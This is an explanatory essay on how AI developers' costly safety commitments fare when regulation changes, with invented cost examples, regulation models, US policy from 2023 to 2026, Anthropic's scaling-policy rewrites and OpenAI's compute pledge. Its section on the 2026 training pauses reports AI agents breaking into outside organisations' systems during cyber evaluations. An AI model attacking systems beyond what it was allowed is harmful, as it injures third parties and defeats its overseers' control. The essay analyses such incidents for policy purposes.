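# How AI developers' costly safety commitments can survive changes in regulation

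## Why safety spending is at risk when the rules may change

Companies that train advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend money, computing power and time on making those systems safe. They would do some of this work anyway, because it makes their products easier to sell. For example, few businesses want a chatbot that insults their customers. They do some of it only because they promised to or because a law requires it. A costly safety commitment is a promise or legal duty to spend resources on safety that the company would save by dropping the commitment.

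Before releasing a new model, a developer that wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon has to hire specialists, and the model earns nothing while they work. Security also takes resources. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, has the model, and guarding them against a capable thief takes staff and hardware and slows researchers down. Safety training is a further expense, which Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, says includes collecting or generating extra training data, paying people to label it, and red-teaming (attacking the model on purpose to find its failures). Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that in 2023 the G7 governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct asking developers to test for biological threats, spend on cybersecurity and invest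 in safety research.

Whether safety spending pays off often depends on what governments do later. A firm that builds a testing team before a law requires one has an advantage if the law passes and its rivals have to rush to comply, but if the law never passes, it has spent money that its rivals saved. "Policy reversal" here means that a rule on which a firm based its safety spending is repealed, weakened, delayed or never adopted. It affects two decisions. The spending decision is whether to pay for a safeguard now, before anyone knows whether the rule will last. The keeping decision is whether to go on paying after the rule has gone. The two are easily confused, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

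### The two decisions in numbers

In this invented example, a developer can install a safeguard now for 100. If the rule survives, the safeguard is worth 160, net of running costs, because it lets the developer keep selling wherever the rule applies. If a new government repeals the rule, the safeguard is worth nothing. The developer can also wait, then retrofit the safeguard for 120 if the rule survives or spend nothing if it is repealed. The developer estimates a 60% chance that the rule will survive.

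| Choice | Rule survives (60%) | Rule repealed (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | +60 | −100 | −4 |
| Wait | +40 | 0 | +24 |
| Spend now, with a payment of 70 on repeal | +60 | −30 | +24 |

Waiting is worth 28 more than spending now. If p is the chance that the rule survives, spending now is worth 160p − 100 and waiting is worth 40p, so the two are equal when p is 100/120, or about 83%. A firm that only asked whether the safeguard pays for itself would go ahead whenever p is above 62.5%. Between those two figures, the safeguard is a good investment, but the firm is right to postpone it.

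A promise to pay the firm 70 if the rule is repealed closes the gap, as the last row of the table shows. If p is the probability that the rule survives, the payment needed is (100 − 120p)/(1 − p), which is 80 at even odds and 20 when survival is 80% likely. A promise like this from a government or an insurer is called a reversal guarantee. It works only if firms that waited are not paid, because paying them too would raise the expected value of waiting by the same 28.

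The example assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk and can always retrofit in time. The table also omits the harm to the public of living with a system that lacks the safeguard while the firm waits. Finally, the example makes the extreme assumption that the safeguard is worthless after repeal. If cautious customers still paid 30 for it, the threshold for spending now would fall only modestly, from 83% to about 78%.

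Suppose the firm spent the 100 and the rule was then repealed. It can't recover that money. Running the safeguard costs 50 a year, and the firm loses another 30 a year in sales to rivals that have switched theirs off and sell a faster or less restrictive product. So the firm keeps the safeguard only if dropping it would cost at least 80 a year in penalties, departing staff, angry customers or anything else. If the rivals keep their safeguards too, the firm doesn't lose those sales, and the threshold falls to 50. If dropping the safeguard would cost something in between, say 60, each firm keeps its safeguard if it expects the others to keep theirs, and drops it if it expects them to drop theirs.

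If a firm receives the payment of 70 whether or not it maintains the safeguard, it still saves 80 by dropping the safeguard. It ends up with 70 − 80 = −10 if it keeps the safeguard and 70 if it drops it.

Adding an upkeep condition also has a cost. If the firm must run the safeguard for a year to collect 70, it would rather forgo the money, because the year costs it 80. The guarantee then no longer helps with the spending decision. To get the firm to spend on the safeguard and run it for a year, the payment has to be 150.

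The chance that a rule will return can lead a firm to keep a safeguard it would otherwise drop. Suppose the rule either returns after a year or never does. Dropping the safeguard saves 80 now but risks a retrofit costing 120, so the firm keeps it for the year if it thinks the chance of return is above two thirds, or above about 42% if its rivals are keeping theirs too.

### Why firms wait, and why governments struggle to reassure them

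The gap between 62.5% and 83% is an instance of a general result about investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) notes that firms cannot recover most investment spending but can usually delay it to learn more. A firm that commits today gives up the chance to learn first, and the textbook rule of investing whenever expected returns exceed the cost leaves out the value of that chance. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later developed the idea into a book-length theory. Pindyck concludes that stable and credible policy may do more to stimulate investment than tax incentives or interest rates.

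The case for waiting applies to some kinds of safety spending more than others. A firm can move a security team to other work and recover part of its cost, but it can't recover computing time spent on safety research or weeks lost to a delayed launch. Some spending also can't be put off indefinitely, because pre-release tests have to be done before launch. The value of waiting probably matters most for large, specialised spending that a firm makes ahead of a rule.

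A government could try to supply the missing stability by promising to leave the rule alone, but firms have reason to doubt the promise. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a plan can be best when a government announces it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem known as time inconsistency. One of their examples is patents. The promise of a patent gives people a reason to work on an invention, but once the invention exists, free copying is the efficient policy, and a government that decided afresh would withdraw the protection. Their other example is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. People build there because they know that once they do, the government will find it worthwhile to put up dams and levees. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), issued when the two economists won the prize, gives an example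 closer to safety spending, in which a government promises a tax cut for investment and withdraws it once firms have invested.

The mathematics is short. Take two periods, with firms' decisions x₁ and x₂, policies π₁ and π₂, and a measure of social welfare S that depends on all four. Firms choose x₁ with an eye on the policy they expect later, and the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how they respond. A government that picks π₂ in the second period treats x₁ as settled, and its best choice satisfies

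(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

When the later government sets policy in the second period, it has no reason to count the effect of that policy on earlier investment, multiplied by the investment's value to society, because firms have already either invested or not. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the result is worse than under a binding rule even if the later policymaker weighs the entire future correctly.

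An election poses a different problem because it can change the people in government and their aims, and a new government may repeal a rule that the old one would have kept. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration immediately changes expectations, and therefore current decisions. To a developer estimating whether a rule will survive, repeal by a new government looks much like a reversal by the government that made the rule, but the two need different remedies. A government that binds itself to a rule has dealt with its own temptation to abandon it, but not necessarily with its successor. A rule that nobody can change is also poorly suited to unexpected events. According to the Nobel Prize summary, later research on monetary policy therefore turned away from rigid rules and towards institutions such as independent central banks. This drawback seems at least as serious for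 AI, where a rule written for one generation of models may make little sense for the next.

Firms have the same problem with their own promises. A pledge to maintain a safeguard is attractive when a company makes it, since it may win over recruits, customers and officials, but the annual cost of 80 comes later. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking the promise or makes breaking it impossible.

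So far the firm has taken the odds of repeal as given, but a large developer may be able to change them. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) examines environmental rules that work only if firms first make irreversible investments to lower the cost of compliance. A firm can refuse to invest, and the regulator then has to give up the rule because complying would be too expensive for the industry. This resembles what economists call hold-up, where one party sinks money into a relationship and the other uses that to demand better terms, except that here the firm gains leverage by not investing.

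The invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 160 is a loss the firm avoids by complying, so it would prefer no rule at all. Spending now costs 100. Waiting costs 120 if the rule survives, or 72 on average given a 60% chance of survival, so the gap is still 28. But suppose this firm's refusal to spend unnerves the regulator and cuts the chance of survival to 30%. Waiting then costs only 36 on average, and the payment on repeal needed to make the firm spend now rises from 70 to 160. A firm with a guarantee of that size would gain 60 if the rule were repealed, which would give it an obvious reason to lobby for repeal.

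Gersbach and Glazer found that an emissions tax on its own may not overcome the problem, while tradeable permits can: there is then an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government keeps the rule, even if no permits change hands. Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, gets a related result for an industry of many small firms, none of which can move the regulator alone. If the regulator will later set one uniform standard to suit the industry's costs, then the more firms invest, the tighter the standard and the stronger each firm's reason to invest. Either all of them do or none do, and to a single firm this looks just like uncertainty about the regulator. With tradeable permits, more investment means cheaper permits and less reason to follow the crowd, which leaves one predictable outcome. (Karp also finds that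 a small amount of private information among firms is enough to remove the all-or-nothing result.)

Frontier AI has a handful of developers, each large enough for a regulator to notice, so the strategic version of the hold-up problem looks like the closer match. It is much less clear what developers would trade in a permit market, because one company's well-guarded weights do not offset the theft of another's. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) studies a different cure for hold-up, using taxes to fund subsidies, which at least does not need a permit market.

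Karp also notes that California's climate law, AB32, lets the governor adjust its targets if there is a "threat of significant economic harm". This is an escape clause, a term that lets the promiser stop complying under stated conditions. An industry that has declined to invest can help create that threat.

### What models of AI regulation find

Two recent papers directly model investment in AI safety. Both treat the rule as permanent, so they describe its effects while it is in force.

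*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between the creator of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The creator moves first and brings the system to safety level β₀ at a cost of c₀β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Revenue is rβ₁, so safer products earn more, and the two bargain beforehand over how to split it. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either party or both.

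An example with c₀, c₁ and r all equal to 1 and revenue split evenly shows how a weak rule can reduce safety. With no rule, each party contributes 0.25 and the product's safety level reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires 0.49 from the specialist alone, the creator can cut its own effort to zero, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the creator's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to nearly zero. In this example, any required minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by up to a quarter of its original level. The paper proves that some minimum has this effect whenever both parties get a share of the revenue.

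Rules on both parties can do the opposite. If they require a safety level of 0.5 from the creator and 1 from the final product, safety doubles and each party's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The parties could not reach this result by agreement, because each bears the whole cost of its own effort but receives only part of the revenue. The specialist would therefore cut back once the creator had done its share. Laufer and colleagues describe the regulation as a commitment device that both sides would pay to have, and suggest this may be part of why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

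The model does not cover repeal, but its formulas can be used to calculate the effects. Suppose the rule is repealed after the creator has invested 0.5 and before the specialist moves. The specialist then adds 0.25 instead of the 0.5 the rule would have required. The creator earns 0.125, less than if there had never been a rule, and the specialist earns about 0.31, more than under any of the other arrangements. A creator that expected the repeal would therefore invest less.

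Tsoy finds that minimum safety requirements do not backfire. In the model, one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents and can add safety training of their own. A minimum for the firms raises investment if they fall below it and changes nothing if they already exceed it. A minimum for the provider never lowers total safety investment. Very strict rules do cut profit, however, and if too little is left, firms may refuse to use the system or the provider may leave the market. Without regulation, the provider tends to invest too little because the fees it negotiates do not pay it for all the benefit it creates.

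Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason. In Laufer and colleagues' game, an unregulated specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever level it receives. The product is therefore less safe when the creator invests less in safety, and a weak floor limits the damage just enough to make underinvestment profitable. In Tsoy's game, the firms raise the product's safety to a target of their own, so a floor below that target has no effect. Neither paper tries to test which game is closer to how companies behave when they build on someone else's model.

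The assumptions limit how widely either result applies. In their proofs, Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs, a market that rewards safety, and strict penalties for anyone who falls short. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, identical firms and a technology that does not let one firm drive out the rest, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Many of the costliest commitments address those risks, and ordinary customers may never reward a firm for reducing them.

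### US policy from 2023 to 2026

Developers in the United States have had to guess at real odds like those in the invented example. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected their model weights and the results of their red-teaming. Congress had not passed a law with the same requirements, so the next president could revoke the order with a signature. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

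Other governments were also moving to loosen AI regulation that year. Kraus lists the European Commission's withdrawal of its AI liability directive, the Swedish prime minister's call to pause the rollout of the EU's AI Act, and a proposal in the US Congress to ban most state AI laws without putting federal ones in their place. Not all of it followed from the American election, or from any election. France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing the idea about 18 months later, under the same president.

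After the federal government stepped back, most of the remaining American AI rules were state laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. An executive order cannot overturn a state statute, so the laws remained, but developers complying with them had to account for the chance that a court or Congress would overturn them.

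Then the direction changed. In September 2026 Trump himself signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies, and on 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The party also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, its first majority since 2011. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may now move faster than Congress. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

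A company that cut its safety spending in 2025 because it expected light regulation is now also at risk if regulation tightens, and may have to pay to retrofit safety measures. Members of both parties are backing rules for frontier models, but Trump can still veto bills, and Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

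## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

A developer can promise to adopt a safeguard without knowing whether governments will ever require it. The best-known promise of this kind came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because governments had not acted as it had hoped.

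The policy was the first safety framework, meaning a published document in which a developer states which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

### How the first version worked

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a certain capability. A conditional commitment, by contrast, binds a company only if other companies make or keep the same promise. Much of the later argument was about whether Anthropic's promise had been conditional in this sense all along.

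Anthropic (2023) loosely modeled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous biological materials. AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that succeeded at half of a set of tasks chosen as early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

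For each level, Anthropic had to have containment measures, mostly security against theft, ready before it trained a model, and deployment measures ready before anyone used it. At ASL-3, security had to be strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, and that a state could steal them only at significant expense. Before release, leading experts had to try and fail to extract information from the model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe.

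Anthropic planned to test for dangerous capabilities every three months, and also every time a model's "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) quadrupled. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to trigger a warning when a model reached a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test could then have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which is two-thirds of the dangerous level.

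If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the warning was correct. If it was a false alarm, Anthropic could write better tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

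A pause like this could cost far more than testing or security, because the company would stop improving its product while its rivals carried on. Anthropic therefore also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but it gave no figure.

### A wider way out

The first version had a narrow escape clause. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments. It would also justify the decision publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition didn't qualify, and in a footnote Anthropic rejected the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too.

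A year later, Anthropic accepted a version of that excuse in a new footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

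The wider clause was reasonable in one respect, since a framework that slows only the cautious developers could make things worse. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and helped develop the idea of these policies, had suggested something similar for that reason in 2023. But under METR's version, a developer would exhaust its other options before relying on the clause, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

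Anthropic loosened other terms at the same time or soon after. Version 2.0 let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve interim measures in place of the specified safeguards if the measures gave the same level of assurance. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Version 2.1, in March 2025, ended the commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, in May 2025, dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

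Each change had a plausible reason, and none altered the main commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy still addressed how far that commitment depended on rivals only in a footnote.

### What version 3.0 changed

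Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments included keeping protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 protections it already had. Its plans for more capable models had included security good enough to stop thieves working for a state, but version 3.0 made this a recommendation to the industry.

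Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors didn't have them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

In exchange, Anthropic offered to disclose more. Every three to six months it would publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal models that posed significant further risks. Each report would assess the overall danger and give Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. Anthropic would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grade its own progress towards them, though it said explicitly that the goals were not hard commitments. If a competitor had a more effective safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily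 delay a release.

Anthropic then amended the policy four times by July. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July, contains two narrower promises to delay. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

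Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or whose use in research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Under the old policy, a model triggered further duties if it could do the job of one entry-level researcher. In July Anthropic clarified that the new threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. That may be a sensible way to define runaway progress, but it also sets a very high threshold for the remaining promises to delay.

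Anthropic kept paying for all the safeguards it had already built but withdrew a promise to pay for future ones. This is roughly what one would expect from the economics. Anthropic had found ASL-3 affordable to run, while the next level required enormous spending whose value depended on rivals and governments doing their part.

### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of a firm losing sales to rivals without safeguards, but with much higher stakes. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

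The argument holds only if a pause at Anthropic would not lead others to slow down and the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Either premise may be true, but Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to believe both, and the policy gives little evidence for them.

The political climate was another reason. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected the most demanding safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited an estimate from the research institute RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models were capable enough to need these safeguards, so the 2023 policy was in effect a bet that regulation would arrive in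 time. Instead, policy in Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained it in a blog post that Williams and Freund discuss. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers in the time available, short of pausing development, possibly for years. But he also wrote that he had known for some time that the prospects for regulation were poor, and that he mainly wanted to fix flaws in the policy's design. The lack of an expected law made the promise harder to keep, but it only partly explains the change, because Karnofsky would have wanted to rewrite parts of the promise anyway.

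One of those flaws was that the promise gave everyone involved a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a danger threshold, because declaring that it had could force the company to pause. The tests are inconclusive enough to allow this. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

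Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Despite this finding, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Nothing suggests that Anthropic skewed the result, but outsiders had no good way to check.

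If a company can't be trusted to declare that a threshold has been crossed when doing so is expensive, another remedy is to keep the promised pause and let somebody else decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has moved a little in this direction with outside review of its Risk Reports, but it must commission a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, asks for one.

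### What the critics said

Many people outside the company had taken the promise to be binding. Some critics say that Anthropic employees told them so directly, and one recalls more than a dozen such conversations. Others argue that people chose jobs partly because of it. In these critics' view, dropping the promise was more than an ordinary revision of a working document, because the pause was what had made the policy worth having. One critic argued that if the leadership can change the policy whenever it thinks a pause would be a mistake, the real condition for a pause was always that the leadership wanted one.

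Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He was less convinced that many people had relied on specific promises, and said he had seen few concrete examples.

Both sides can be right. The 2024 footnote disclosed the condition, and anyone who read it closely had fair warning. But the value of a public promise depends largely on what people believe about it. Anthropic benefited from recruits and the public believing the stronger reading, and as Williams and Freund note, it didn't correct them.

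Williams and Freund, who are giving their own views rather than GovAI's, started out rather negative and became more positive. They think that losing the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think that a pause would have been a credible alarm because it is expensive, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies a release will not get the same reaction. They worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adopting the added transparency. But they value the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models, and agree that the collective action problem is real.

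They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, for example a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. This is a good idea, partly because a headcount is easy to check, whereas people can disagree about whether progress on security is "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic came close to offering a minimum in version 2.0, where it estimated that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, but it presented this as an expectation rather than a promise. A company could relabel jobs or hire cheaply to reach a minimum, but the commitment would still be much harder to abandon quietly.

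### Is an honest, weaker promise better?

Williams and Freund compare three options and prefer the third. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else.

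The comparison is fair if Anthropic was never going to pause. They thought a pause unlikely even before the rewrite. But a promise can do the public some good even if the company will probably break it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pause would cost the company somewhere between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, that breaking its promise would cost it 30 in lost trust, and that it has no other reason to pause. It would then pause whenever the cost was below 30, which is 30% of the time, and break its promise the other 70%. Without the promise, it would never pause.

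On average, the promise leaves the company worse off by 25.5, of which 4.5 comes from the pauses it carries out and 21 from lost trust. The company would be better off without the promise even if the public would not. This is a reason for caution when a company says it is giving up a commitment for the sake of honesty, because it would gain from doing so whether or not the explanation is sincere.

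Dropping a promise early also has drawbacks. Some people trust Anthropic less because of the rewrite, so part of the 30 is lost anyway, and the company's next promise is less credible. The argument for acting early is that the company explained itself before any emergency, when outsiders had time to object.

A promise can also affect a company before anyone tests it, which the example leaves out. The evidence here supports making strong promises, provided that they are achievable. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky believes that the company would not otherwise have made its models as resistant to misuse in this area. The work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a public requirement gave them a common goal.

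The same pressure had worse effects when the goal was vague or out of reach. Karnofsky describes preparations for the next level, ASL-4, as a choice between long shots and ordinary gradual improvement, with little of the earlier urgency. He also worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from basic security. His account supports replacing a distant, open-ended promise with nearer, more specific ones, but it doesn't explain why those should be non-binding. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both are real steps, but we can't infer much from them about what the company will do when a goal conflicts with a product launch.

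The argument for honesty justifies dropping Anthropic's unlimited promise to pause, which had become too vague and too dependent on other people. It is a weaker defence of replacing that promise with a list of goals, because Anthropic could have chosen something in between, with fixed minimums, outside judges and a harder procedure for changing the terms.

### The training pauses of 2026

Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work, though no law required it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security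 efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

These pauses count against the view that competition makes it impossible for a leading developer to stop, even briefly. They also show that a developer can drop a promise to pause and still choose to pause. Anthropic had already clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to stop whenever it saw fit.

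These pauses are poor evidence that advance promises are unnecessary. Both companies acted after their own systems had attacked real organisations, when carrying on could have brought more victims, lawsuits and political trouble. Anthropic had made its 2023 promise for a harder case, in which a test gives a warning but nobody has yet been hurt and rivals are carrying on. A company that stops for a few weeks after an accident may not stop for a year to prevent one. It may also have helped that the two companies were in trouble at the same time, since each had less reason to fear falling behind the other.

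It is also unclear whether the old policy would have done better. Its final versions had formal thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but listed cyberattacks only as a capability that needed further study. A developer writing if-then commitments has to guess which dangers will matter, and here the danger came from cyberattacks, for which Anthropic had set no formal threshold. A developer with discretion can respond to dangers it did not foresee, but it can also respond to commercial pressure, and outsiders learn only afterwards which of the two it responded to.

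### Who can stop a rewrite

The procedure for amending the policy has barely changed since 2023. In version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board of directors must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it need not give the public advance notice.

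Since version 3.2, the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The Trust's approval matters most when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve Risk Reports themselves, but here the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve. This is a real check on Anthropic's use of the reasoning behind the 2024 escape clause, which it could have invoked without the Trust's consent.

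But the check is itself part of the policy, so the board could remove it after consulting the Trust, even if the Trust objected. The Trust has a stronger power outside the policy, the right to elect some of Anthropic's directors, but using it to contest a particular amendment would be slow and imprecise. The policy is therefore a weak commitment device. The executives who would face the commercial pressure of a pause can propose dropping the promise, and only the company's own board has to agree.

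## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power, and money set aside in other industries

Anthropic promised to have certain safeguards ready at certain levels of capability, whatever they cost. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had instead promised an amount of resources. On 5 July 2023, it pledged a fifth of its computing power to working out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It announced a team for this work, called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Within about a year, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether it was keeping the pledge. Outsiders could not settle the matter, even though a percentage ought to be easier to check than a safeguard.

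### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. Near the top, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting systems smarter than humans to do what people intend.

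The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to computing power that OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, but some readers missed this limit. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, said the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute, which sounds as if it includes computing power acquired later. The South China Morning Post wrote of computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which doesn't make clear whether OpenAI would be getting the chips or using them during those years.

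The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left, and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team had never come close to 20%. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

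OpenAI did respond to US senators that summer, writing that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team, and that it was still keeping the pledge. The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute. The team's shortage of computing power therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge.

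But the letter also changed the purpose of the pledge, from aligning superhuman systems to AI safety in general. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models safer. A reader would reasonably have concluded that those efforts didn't count towards the 20%.

### One allocation, several percentages

In this invented example, a developer has 100 units of computing capacity when it makes its pledge and throughout the first year, 200 in the second year, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. It gives 20 units to alignment research every year, or 80 unit-years in all.

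| What the percentage is a share of | Size of the base, in unit-years | Share that 80 unit-years represents |
|---|---|---|
| One year's use of the original capacity | 100 | 80% |
| Four years' use of the original capacity | 400 | 20% |
| Everything the developer uses in four years | 1,500 | 5.3% |

The developer exactly meets its promise if the base is four years' use of the original capacity. If the base is everything it uses, it owes 300 unit-years and delivers about a quarter of them. If the base is one year's use, it owes only 20 unit-years and could have met the promise by giving alignment 5 units a year. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

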